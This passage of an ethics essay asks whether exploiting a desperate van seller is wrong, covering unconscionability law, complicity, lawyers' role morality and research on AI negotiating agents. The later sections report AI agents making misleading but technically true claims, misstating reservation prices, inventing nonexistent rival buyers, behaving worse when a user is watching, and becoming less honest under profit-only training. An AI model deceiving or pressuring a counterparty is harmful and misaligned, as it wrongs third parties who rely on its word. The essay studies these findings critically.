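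Tsuruda wants courts to ask instead whether enforcing a contract treats both sides as equals in their basic interests, such as having a home. This test would have helped the families in Chicago. It would less clearly help the van's seller, since the $2,600 lets her keep her home. Sample's and Snyder's needs-based accounts of fairness had the same problem with her case.

Courts also have a practical reason to be cautious about refusing to enforce unfair contracts. If anyone could escape a contract by showing that the price was unfair, judges would have to decide what makes a price fair, which philosophers still dispute. A court can therefore enforce a bargain without implying that the stronger side behaved well.

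### Epstein's objection

The law professor Richard Epstein argued in 1975 that judges should give the unconscionability doctrine only a small role in policing faults in the bargaining. He objected to using it to protect people because they are poor, unemployed or members of disadvantaged groups. In a passage Tsuruda quotes, he thought it hard to deny that most such people could "fend for themselves in most market situations". The contract theorist Charles Fried called it paternalistic to suggest that poor people can't understand contracts or weigh risks.

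Epstein also worried about later customers. A used sofa is worth much less than a new one, so a store that can take back only the sofa may lose money when a customer stops paying. A cross-collateral clause reduces that loss. Without it, the store might raise prices, ask for larger deposits or stop selling on credit to people like Williams. The dissenting judge in her case pointed out that a washing machine bought on credit could become a source of income.

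*Mistaken Judicial Activism* (1985) makes the economic argument more generally. If both sides could have chosen different terms and didn't, a judge who rules out the terms they chose leaves them both worse off. The argument assumes that both sides knew what they were choosing, so it is persuasive for the van sale but much weaker for a clause that Williams may never have read.

How much lending disappears also depends on the remedy courts choose. Suppose a lender makes 100 payday loans of $300, each with a $45 fee, and every borrower would otherwise repay. If courts let some borrowers keep the $300 and pay nothing, the lender loses money once 14 of them succeed, even before paying staff and rent, because the $4,200 in lost loans exceeds the $3,870 in fees from the other 86. If courts instead cut the fee to $20 for those 14, the lender gives up only $350. Admiralty courts similarly replace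 an extortionate price with a reasonable one, so tug crews still have good reason to answer distress calls.

### Shiffrin's reply: refusing to assist

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin answered the charge of paternalism in 2000, in an argument that Spector sets out at length. Shiffrin defines paternalism as substituting your judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is properly theirs to control, because you think your judgment is better. A person can do this by refusing to act as well as by acting. So a court can't answer the charge just by saying that it declined to act, because its reason for declining also matters.

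Her example is a smoker who asks you to buy him cigarettes. You might refuse because you think he is foolish to smoke, which would be paternalistic. You might instead refuse because you don't want to contribute to his addiction. That is a decision about your own conduct, and he remains free to buy the cigarettes himself.

Shiffrin thinks a court can refuse in the same spirit. A lender who sues a borrower asks the state to use its power to complete the bargain. If the bargain exploits the borrower, the judge can decline to take part without taking a view on whether the borrower was wise to sign. Judges have sometimes described the doctrine in similar terms. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), opens with a phrase about "too hard a bargain for a court of conscience to assist".

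Spector objects that enforcing the contract may not involve the court in any wrong. If free and informed consent removes the unfairness, as Ferguson also believes, the judge would be helping two people carry out a legitimate agreement. Shiffrin's argument depends on the assumption that an agreement can be voluntary and still exploitative.

Spector adds that the weaker side's consent might clear a helper of blame even if the stronger side does wrong. Shiffrin herself describes one person who thinks a deal is unfair but believes that, given the victim's consent, only the exploiter is responsible, and another who thinks that helping would make her a participant in the exploitation. Spector rightly objects that consent is present in both cases and that Shiffrin hasn't shown why it clears the helper in only one of them. Someone who thinks the seller's acceptance did not waive her complaint against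 the user has some reason to think it did not waive her complaint against a helper either, but the claim about the helper needs a separate argument.

Spector also objects that a judge who rewrites a price is doing more than staying out of the matter. This is right only when the judge makes the stronger side owe more. A court that cuts a loan's interest from 200 percent to 24 percent is declining to help the lender collect the rest, which Shiffrin could call a partial refusal to assist. But raising the van's price to $6,000 would mean forcing the user to pay another $3,400, which a refusal to assist can't explain.

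A court may also need more than good motives. Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism is objectionable, whatever its motive, because it expresses the idea that someone can't judge well for herself. Williams's lawyers told the court that she suffered from "mental weakness" and had little education. A judge who relied on that description would insult her even while ruling in her favour, but could avoid the insult by saying only that the store's terms were too one-sided to enforce. Shiffrin's reason therefore works best when the court also states it publicly.

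### Whether refusing costs the weaker side the deal

When a court refuses to enforce a bargain, the weaker party has usually received something from it already and has asked the court to refuse. If Williams had won at trial, she could have kept her furniture. The van's seller would raise unconscionability only if she got a better offer before Friday. Otherwise she would hand over the van and take the $2,600. In these cases unconscionability doesn't deprive the weaker party of the deal, because she decides whether to raise it.

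Refusing to enforce an unfair contract can harm people who haven't made their bargains yet. A lender hands over its money first and depends on the courts to get it back, so it may turn away borrowers whose contracts a judge might not enforce. A buyer who pays cash for a van depends on the courts much less. Epstein's worry is therefore more serious for loans than for sales completed on the spot.

Shiffrin accepts this drawback. She treats the duty not to assist exploitation as a side constraint, meaning a limit that holds even when breaking it would produce better results. You may refuse to buy the smoker's cigarettes even if you know someone else will buy him more. Likewise, she thinks the state would have reason to refuse its help even if abandoning the doctrine would be more efficient and allow more generous redistribution.

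That answers the charge of paternalism, but it doesn't help a borrower who can no longer get a loan. The state can reduce the harm by cutting unfair charges instead of voiding whole loans, or by helping people who lose access to credit. If the user asks someone for help before the van sale, that person has a harder choice, because refusing could leave the seller with no buyer by Friday.

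## Whether someone who drafts or negotiates the deal shares the wrong

Shiffrin's case for refusing to assist an exploitative bargain depends on there being something objectionable about assisting. In the van sale, the user wanted a low price, but the assistant wrote to the seller, proposed $2,600 and got her to accept. She could accuse the assistant of complicity, meaning that it shares responsibility for the user's wrong because it helped. Or she could say that it broke its own duty to her, such as a duty not to deceive her. Many people doubt that software can owe duties to anyone, so it is easier to start with a human negotiator in the assistant's place.

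### Complicity and a helper's own duties

Nobody can be complicit in a wrong that didn't happen. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that helping with a wrong is bad because the wrong is bad. If the seller's consent cancels the unfairness of the price, as Ferguson believes, the negotiator hasn't helped with a wrong. The same is true if the seller's $100 gain makes the sale permissible, as the nonworseness claim implies.

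The negotiator can break a duty of their own even if the user does nothing wrong. Suppose the user sincerely believes that $2,600 is a normal price, and the negotiator, without telling the user, invents a safety recall to close the sale. That lie wrongs the seller even if she sees through it and refuses to sell. Complicity usually requires more than the negotiator's own conduct. In criminal law, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an accessory is generally liable only if the crime goes ahead, though encouraging the criminal can be enough.

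On Ferguson's view, a helper's conduct can even make the price wrongful. If the negotiator gives the seller too little time to think before she answers, her consent may be invalid. If it is, the user wrongs her by paying $2,600, which might otherwise have been permissible.

It is harder to show that the negotiator has their own duty to get the seller a fair price. Her complaint is that the user kept too much of the gain, and the negotiator may keep none of it. Courts also give lawyers few duties to the other side. Pizzimenti (1989) notes in *Prohibiting Lawyers From Assisting in Unconscionable Transactions* that people who sued an opponent's lawyer for malpractice lost because they had never been that lawyer's clients. The negotiator is more likely to have duties about how they treat the seller, such as a duty not to lie to her or pry into her private life.

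### How much blame a helper shares

*On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin's summary of their book, distinguishes complicity from committing a wrong together. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for it. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits.

Someone can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to happen. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the theory of complicity to fertility clinics that push expensive extra treatments without good evidence that they work. A doctor who provides these treatments may not share the clinic's commercial aims, but is still complicit because the doctor acts voluntarily, knows what the clinic is doing, and supplies something the clinic can't do without.

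How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on several factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the theory, gives this formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero on responsibility and so deserves no blame. Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Contribution includes how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong, whether it could be undone and whether the helper did any of the planning. Shared purpose is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's aims.

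The formula is better as a checklist than as arithmetic. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. Someone who eagerly helps with a trivial wrong (badness 0.1, everything else 1) scores 1.1, while someone who gives essential help with a murder but doesn't care whether it succeeds scores only 1. The formula ranks these two people wrongly unless the score for shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is.

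Lepora and Goodin also show that a helper can be more to blame than the person who commits the wrong. In one of their examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. Ignorance can have a similar effect. If the user knows nothing about vans and trusts an expert who recommends $2,600, the expert may deserve most of the blame.

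The philosopher Christopher Kutz puts less weight on causal contribution. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), he holds everyone who took part in the firebombing of Dresden accountable for it, regardless of how much difference each of them made, because each intended to play a part in the raid. Lawson, in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (2013), extends this principle to people who take part knowingly, whether or not they succeed in contributing.

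### Four ways to help with the van sale

| What the helper does | Contribution to the low price | Does the helper share the aim of a low price? |
|---|---|---|
| Types up terms that both sides have agreed | Slight | Not necessarily |
| Advises the user on price | Large, if the user follows advice to offer $2,600 | Depends on the advice |
| Works out the seller's lowest price | Often large | Usually |
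| Presses the deadline in the negotiation | Carries out the advantage-taking | Yes, at least for the length of the job |

Someone who types up the agreement does little to make the price unfair, because the parties have already settled it. The typist may not even know about the rent, and Lepora and Goodin's account would assign only a little blame to one who did. On Kutz's view, it matters whether the typist means to help get the van cheaply or only to produce an accurate document. Lawson's version is stricter, since it is enough that the typist knows what is going on. That seems too harsh if the seller wants a written agreement as much as the user does.

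Advice on price can make the deal better or worse. An adviser who reports that similar vans sell for $6,000 helps the user make a fair offer. If the adviser instead recommends offering $2,600 because of the deadline, they help plan the unfair deal, and the fact that the user made the final decision does not excuse them.

An estimate of the seller's lowest price has fewer innocent uses. A user with only $2,600 might want to know whether it is worth calling her. But for a user who could pay $6,000, the main use of the estimate is to show how little they can get away with paying. If they would have offered $4,000 but offer $2,600 because of the estimate, she loses $1,400. It also matters whether the helper works out the estimate from what she said about her rent or searches her family's social media for signs of eviction.

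A negotiator who writes to the seller, "You need this by Friday, and nobody else is going to call", is using her vulnerability to get the deal. On Wood's and Goodin's accounts of exploitation, using her vulnerability like this makes the deal wrong, so the negotiator is a co-principal rather than a secondary contributor. The lookout in a bank robbery is also a co-principal, since he has a different job from the people with the guns but follows the same plan.

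An AI assistant may do several of these things in response to one instruction, such as "get me this van as cheaply as you can". The user may never ask it to estimate the seller's lowest price or to mention the deadline, so whether it does either depends on how it interprets the instruction.

### Whether consent to the deal covers the helper

If you lend a friend your car, you have no complaint against the person who hands him the keys. Your permission would be of little use if nobody could help him act on it. Likewise, if the seller waived her complaint against the user about the price, it is hard to see how she could keep the same complaint against the negotiator.

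Spector suggested that her consent might also clear the helper while leaving the user to blame. She could clear the helper, for example by telling the negotiator, "I know you're only doing your job." But she doesn't do that just by accepting $2,600, and she may not even know that anyone is helping the user.

Her consent also can't cover things she doesn't know about. Suppose she thinks she is chatting with an ordinary buyer, while the negotiator is working from an estimate based on her private messages. Agreeing to sell the van at that price doesn't give anyone permission to read her messages. She could object to that even if $2,600 were a fair price.

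### The defence from professional role

A negotiator might say that this is just their job. Lawyers have the most developed version of this defence. *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers* (Wu, 2025) describes the "standard conception" of a lawyer's job, in which the lawyer takes the client's side, stays neutral about the client's aims and isn't responsible for whether those aims are moral.

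Charles Fried defended this conception in 1976 by comparing a lawyer to a friend. He and the legal scholar Stephen Pepper argue that clients need lawyers to exercise their legal rights. As Pizzimenti explains, Fried thinks a lawyer isn't morally responsible for helping with a wrong that a reasonably just legal system permits. Tim Dare argues that moral reasons justify having the role of lawyer, but that the role's own rules then guide the lawyer. Similarly, a referee applies the rules of a game without asking which team deserves to win.

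The legal scholar Bradley Wendel gives a different reason in *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation*. He argues that people disagree about morality and use law to settle their disagreements for the time being, and that lawyers who acted on their own moral views would undo that settlement. The argument has some force in the van sale, since there are at least half a dozen rival tests of a fair price. A client who hires a lawyer to buy a van hasn't asked the lawyer to choose among them.

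Richard Wasserstrom worried that roles make people ignore things that would otherwise matter. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on his work give two of his other examples, a parent who puts their own children ahead of needier ones and a scientist who pursues knowledge without regard to its uses. We might accept the parent's choice and still question the scientist's. Wasserstrom also doubted that legal institutions are fair enough for lawyers to leave moral judgments about the outcome to them.

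The philosopher David Luban replies to Pepper that it is good for people to make their own choices, but that this doesn't make everything they choose good. He also points out that the law permits some bad conduct because a ban would be too vague, expensive or intrusive to enforce. So the fact that the user may legally pay $2,600 is weak evidence that paying it is fair.

Wendel's argument gives lawyers a good reason not to sabotage a client's lawful plans, but it is weaker support for the view that they share no blame for plans they volunteer to carry out. Fried's and Pepper's argument also applies less strongly to a negotiator than to a trial lawyer, because the user doesn't need professional help to buy a van.

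Some writers would give AI agents a similar role. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that an AI agent should be loyal to the person it acts for except when its actions would break the law. Under that rule, an assistant could press the seller's deadline as hard as the user liked, within the law. But the idea comes from agency law, which also covers third parties. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that nobody could rely on an agent's word if the rules always favoured the person the agent worked for.

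### What lawyers' rules allow

The American Bar Association (ABA) model rules, which states adapt, leave lawyers more freedom than the role defence suggests. Rule 2.1 requires candid advice and lets a lawyer raise moral considerations as well as legal ones, so a lawyer could tell the user that $2,600 would take unfair advantage of the seller. *Out of Bounds Negotiations Ethics*, a training handout, quotes an ABA comment that lawyers don't have to press for every advantage for a client. Rule 1.16 generally allows a lawyer to withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. So a lawyer who helps with the sale can't usually say the rules left no choice.

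The lawyer may not lie to the seller about an important fact, but doesn't have to volunteer facts that would help her. Under a comment to Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*, negotiators' estimates of price or value ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. The lawyer could therefore call the van "worth about $3,000 to us" and not mention the $6,000 listings, but couldn't invent a recall. According to PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, lawyers still debate whether they may misstate the most a client would pay.

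Stricter rules apply when the other side has no lawyer. ACC, an association of company lawyers, says that a lawyer may not imply to such a person that the lawyer is disinterested. Under the comment published by North Dakota Courts, the lawyer may negotiate with someone whose interests conflict with the client's, but the only legal advice the lawyer may give her is to get a lawyer. An assistant that chats sympathetically with the seller about her rent while bargaining against her could easily make her think, wrongly, that it is on her side.

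None of these rules requires a fair price. A 1980 ABA draft would have barred lawyers from helping to write terms they knew, or should have known, were legally prohibited, but the final rules left this out. Pizzimenti wanted a ban on drafting unconscionable terms, because a lawyer can recognise them while the other side often can't. In a study of 100 tenants in Ann Arbor, Michigan, more than half of those who answered thought that clearly unenforceable lease clauses were valid. Tenants may therefore obey such a clause even though no court would uphold it. Pizzimenti's ban would stop lawyers from exploiting that kind of ignorance, but it probably wouldn't affect the van sale, which an American court would be unlikely to find unconscionable.

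### When only one side has a representative

The usual excuse for one-sided loyalty is that someone else speaks for the other side. In court, each side can have a lawyer, and a judge watches them both. Pizzimenti quotes the law professor Harry Jones, who observed that a lawyer drafting a contract in an office is restrained by neither an opponent nor a judge. Similarly, the van seller has to answer a professional negotiator on her own.

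Fried's and Wendel's arguments don't require both sides to have a lawyer, but they are harder to accept when only one side does, because the client's freedom then partly disadvantages someone who is less able to use the legal system. The legal scholar Deborah Rhode has argued that even in court, two advocates may have very unequal resources.

A representative for the seller would help, but might not be enough. The representative could look for other buyers, ask the landlord for another week or keep the deadline secret. If none of this worked, she would still face eviction on Friday, and the buyer's equally skilled negotiator could still hold out for $2,600. The role defence would be stronger because nobody would have taken advantage of her inexperience, but the objection that the user took advantage of her deadline would remain.

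### "Someone else would do it"

A negotiator who did the work may share the wrong even if the user could easily have got the same help elsewhere. Whether other help is available does matter to the seller, since a refusal does her no good if another negotiator gets her to accept $2,600 an hour afterwards.

*An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article about programmes that supply drugs to people who use them, sets out the philosopher Gregory Mellema's account of enabling a harm. In its example, Red sells Pat a gun, and Pat uses it to commit murder. Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun from someone else, because Red supplied a key ingredient. On Kutz's view, too, being replaceable is no excuse. Lepora and Goodin consider how essential a contribution was, so on their account being replaceable might reduce the blame but wouldn't remove it.

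A negotiator may also argue that refusing could leave the seller with no buyer and no rent. This is a helper's version of the nonworseness claim. This argument and the excuse that someone else would do the job weaken each other. If someone else will certainly help, the seller will get her rent without this negotiator. Otherwise, the unfair deal depends on the negotiator's help.

In practice the negotiator can't be sure what will happen. Suppose that after a refusal there is an 80 percent chance that the user finds another negotiator and pays $2,600, a 10 percent chance that they bargain for themselves and pay $4,000, and a 10 percent chance that they give up. The seller's expected gain over no sale is

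0.8 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,500 + 0.1 × $0 = $230

This is more than the $100 she gains if the negotiator helps. But the calculation assumes that her reservation price reflects everything she would lose by eviction. If eviction would be $3,000 worse for her than that price implies, a sale at $2,600 is worth $3,100 to her. The 10 percent chance of no sale then costs her $310 on average, while the chance of a better price adds only $140. So concern for the seller could be a reason to refuse or a reason to help, depending on how likely the user is to give up and how bad eviction would be.

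Choosing the best outcome for her may still involve some wrong. Lepora and Goodin describe aid workers who give supplies to a warlord because starving people would otherwise get nothing. They think this may be the lesser evil but is still an evil. Stanbury and colleagues similarly treat complicity as a wrong that can be outweighed but still calls for a response, such as objecting or reducing one's part in it.

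A negotiator who urged the user to pay more, and failed, can argue that $2,600 was the best offer available to the seller. A user who could have paid $6,000 doesn't have that excuse, because their own stinginess kept the price low. Neither does a negotiator who suggested $2,600 in the first place.

### Whether software can wrong anyone

An AI assistant can produce all the messages that a human negotiator would send, but it may not be capable of doing wrong. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, note that people often say machines can't be held accountable because they lack moral agency. If that is right, an assistant scores zero for responsibility in Lepora and Goodin's formula, however much it contributes, and it has no duties of its own to break.

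Someone may still have wronged the seller. If the assistant is a tool, the user who sends it to bargain is responsible for what it does, much as they would be for a letter they wrote. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, found that members of the public hold AI systems responsible alongside their users and designers. It also warns that blaming the system could shield those people from punishment they deserve. A user who blames the assistant for an exploitative bargain could avoid responsibility in the same way.

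The developer is further from the sale and knows nothing about this particular seller, but can know, or be at fault for not knowing, that customers will use the product to bargain with people in trouble. A shop that sells kitchen knives isn't complicit in every stabbing, but a developer who trains an assistant to get the lowest possible price and advertises how well it detects desperation is more like Red selling Pat the gun.

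Responsibility is hardest to assign when the user asks only for a good price and the assistant, without being told to, discovers the seller's deadline and uses it to pressure her. The user didn't plan this, and the developer may not have foreseen it. If the assistant can't be blamed either, the seller may have been badly treated without anyone being fully to blame at the time. But if the user reads the messages before paying, they know how the assistant got the price and could offer her more. If they pay $2,600 anyway, they can no longer say they didn't know.

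## What happens when AI systems bargain for one side

To get the van for $2,600, an assistant has to work out roughly how low the seller would go and then hold out until she agrees to that price. Researchers have run many thousands of negotiations between AI agents, mostly over cheap or imaginary goods. The models they tested are often good at estimating the other side's limit but poor at holding out for it, though training can change that.

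### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. The company's AI model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then did all the bargaining, and nobody could step in once it began. The employees exchanged real goods based on one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

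Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for research. In two of the four runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer than a Haiku agent. The average price was about $20, so these differences are large. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

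People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants gave Opus's deals an average fairness rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Unlike the van's seller, the participants in this market were colleagues clearing out their closets, and losing $2.68 did them no serious harm. The result matters more for the argument about consent. The van's seller knows that $2,600 is a low price, so Ferguson can say that she waived her complaint about it. Someone whose agent sells her bike for $38 doesn't know she has a complaint, so it is hard to see how she could have waived it. Ferguson might answer that she accepted this risk when she let an agent bargain for her, as people do when they hire a cheap lawyer.

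Some participants had told Claude to bargain hard, but this made no significant difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand. Buyers who did so paid no less than other buyers. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the choice of model seems to have affected the other side more than the user's instructions did.

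### Weaker agents and poorer users

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found similar gaps between older models. They had nine models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. They gave the seller's agent the wholesale price and the buyer's agent a budget.

Compared with sales between two DeepSeek-R1 agents, buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with a weaker model received 7 to 14 percent less. The average payment was over $1 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the most expensive items. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) that "stronger agents can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal". "Exploit" here means taking advantage of an opponent's weakness, as a chess player does, which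 needn't be unfair.

The worst results for poorer users came from their own agents. The agents went over budget most often when the budget was small, and one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, overspent in about 12 percent of all its negotiations. Stanford HAI describes a case in which a user wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900. Unlike the van's seller, that user could be worse off than with no deal.

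Agents won larger discounts for buyers with small budgets, partly because a buyer with little money can only complete a purchase at a low price. When buyers had generous budgets, some of their agents revealed the budget when the seller asked, and the seller's agent then demanded more than the list price and got it.

Newer models make fewer outright blunders. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-range models and none for the strongest. But a stronger model didn't always get the larger share of the gain. Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller when it faced other companies' best models.

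### Knowing how low the seller would go

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports the test most similar to the van sale. In its main experiment, a buyer agent and a seller agent traded groceries such as rice and soap. Each had a reservation price, and they made up to six rounds of simultaneous offers. The researchers varied whether each agent knew the other's reservation price or only the range it fell in. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus when the same model played both sides.

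| Model | Both know both reservation prices | Only the buyer knows both | Only the seller knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 32% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 35% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 37% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 33% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 35% | 58% |

Economic theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the gain, but here that side consistently got less than half. If a buyer's agent did this badly with the van, the buyer would pay about $5,300 to $5,600, even though the agent knew the seller would take $2,500.

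The researchers think the uninformed agents did well because they guessed optimistically. In about two-thirds of negotiations, their first offer was beyond what the other side could accept, which had the same effect as a tough bargaining position. The informed agents made less demanding first offers and conceded more.

They weren't being kind, however. An AI judge scored their honesty from 0 to 4, and the averages were close to 1, the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed its lowest price was about $1 higher than it really was.

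The van's seller can't count on doing as well as the uninformed agents. Those agents lost nothing by holding out for another round, but she has only until Friday. She would also be bargaining for herself, and a frightened person may well accept an early offer.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found the same weakness in bargaining over a car sale with ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty. Their main model was Qwen3-235B, and they repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In some negotiations, they gave the seller's agent a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. The agent's written reasoning showed that it took in much of the list, yet the buyer gained. On a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's loss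 could be chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. The agent used the list to offer the buyer terms it valued without asking for much in return.

The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much each side cared about price. If that is also true of the van sale, opening at $2,600 could hurt the seller more than anything the assistant learns about her rent.

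Agents are also bad at finding deals that suit both sides. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, introduced AgenticPay, a set of 160 bargaining tasks that includes apartment rentals, taxi rides and online shopping. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. The agents nearly always reached a deal, but on average they missed 33 to 43 percent of the available gain. Neither role had a consistent advantage. Gemini scored higher as a buyer than as a seller, while Claude scored higher as a seller.

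At most 8.9 percent of any model's deals came close to the largest possible gain and also divided it fairly evenly. A deal counted as even only if the two sides' shares of the possible gain, multiplied together, came to at least 0.20. At $2,600 the van sale scores 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, and fails badly. But at $6,000 it scores 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.17, and fails too. As with other versions of equal division, failing the test is weak evidence that anyone took unfair advantage.

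### Training, deadlines and a user who is watching

The informed agents' restraint may not last. Miceli-Barone and his colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its own profit. Trained as a buyer that knew the seller's reservation price, it paid less than the untrained model by about 45 percent of the surplus, which would be about $2,000 for the van. It also became less honest, although the training did not reward dishonesty. When the researchers allowed offers but no written messages, the trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared, so it had evidently been using messages to persuade sellers to accept less.

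Training the model as a seller was even worse for the other side. One version pushed the average price above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer would have been better off with no deal. These experiments used a single small model, and larger ones may respond differently. The experiments still show how a developer could unintentionally produce a ruthless and misleading negotiator.

The nearest thing to a deadline in this research is a setting Liang and Xu call patience. They told both agents how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. Patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation their design could explain in how the gain was divided, far more than model strength did. The best setting depended on the agent's role and model, so more patience wasn't always better. A number in a prompt is very different from an eviction notice, but the result gives some reason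 to expect that time pressure matters a great deal.

In most of these experiments the user is absent, but someone buying a van would probably check on the assistant as it worked. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, examined the effect of the user's presence in 11,200 runs with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Another AI played a user who talked with one agent during the negotiation, while the other side's agent had only written instructions.

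The side with a user did 13.7 percent better on average, though only 1.4 percent better in a game about a used car. Its agent also misled the other side or otherwise misbehaved towards it in 5.5 percent of runs, compared with 2.6 percent without a user. Most of these cases were misstatements about earlier offers and may have been mistakes. In others, an agent threatened to turn to rival buyers who didn't exist. The rate ranged from 12.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

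This behaviour didn't get the user a better deal. It also occurred in 3.7 percent of runs when the user only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you". An assistant could therefore invalidate the seller's consent by inventing a competing van, even if the user never asked for the lie or learned of it.

### How agents respond to someone who pleads need

Several researchers have tested how agents respond to desperation, nearly always when it is used as a bargaining tactic. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), an early study whose best negotiator was GPT-4, agents could significantly increase their payout by pretending to be desperate. Later models varied in their responses in *EvoEmo* (2025), where buyers expressed sadness or fear to get a lower price. This had little effect on sellers that used GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but sellers that used DeepSeek-V3.1 conceded more.

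An example in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) shows what can go wrong for a person who really is in need. The seller's agent, instructed to act desperate, begs the buyer to help it cover its costs because times are hard. The buyer's agent decides the plea is probably a tactic and plans a low offer. It is right in this case, but the van's seller might write much the same message and mean it. Training an agent to ignore false pleas is a reasonable way to protect users, but it may also lead the agent to ignore sincere ones.

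Agents seldom try to find out which kind they are dealing with. According to *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), about 30 percent of human negotiators' strategies involved listening and asking sympathetic questions, compared with less than 5 percent for the four small OpenAI models it tested. An agent that asks fewer questions is less likely to learn about the van seller's deadline and use it against her, but also less likely to realise that she could lose her home.

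Giving the weaker side its own agent has limits too. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models acting for individuals bargaining with institutions. The agents' success rate fell by 7 percentage points when the institution made very low offers and by 9 points when it stalled. Urgent language alone made no clear difference. The van's buyer could both make a very low offer and stall, and stalling would be especially effective against a seller who has to pay her rent by Friday.

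### A neutral go-between

An AI system could instead work for both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people recruited online negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. One person played a teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. In the control group, the deal each pair reached was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

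Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87 percent). People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final deal 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group.

The timing of disclosure matters. A buyer who needs a domain name before a product launch will hide her deadline while they negotiate the price, because the seller could use it to charge her more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can safely reveal the deadline, and they may find that they both want a quick transfer.

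But by then a deadline the other side knew about has already affected the price. Suppose the van's seller has agreed to $2,600, and a go-between learns that she needs the van for work for another two weeks and that the user doesn't need it yet. Letting her keep it until then might be worth $200 to her and cost the user $50. Her gain would rise from $100 to $300, but the user would still have about 94 percent of the surplus. If the go-between proposed $6,000 instead, the user could reject it.

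The go-between left the price of the domain unchanged in 73 of 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two, although people had asked for a different upfront price in 13 of the interviews. It added terms about payment, timing and who would handle the transfer. These probably made the deals more valuable, but Yang and Nyarko didn't measure how much each side gained. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention people got in the interview, which the control group didn't have.

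The fairness ratings are a reason for caution. People who used the go-between rated their deals 5.55 out of 7 for fairness, compared with 4.84 in the control group, even though the go-between had barely changed the price. The added terms may have made those deals fairer. In the van sale, though, the same procedure could make $2,600 feel fairer to the seller without getting her more money.

A go-between that joined before the two sides agreed on a price might do more to prevent exploitation. It could keep the seller's deadline secret, if the user didn't already know it, or tell both sides what similar vans sell for. It still couldn't make an unwilling user pay more.

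### The missing experiment

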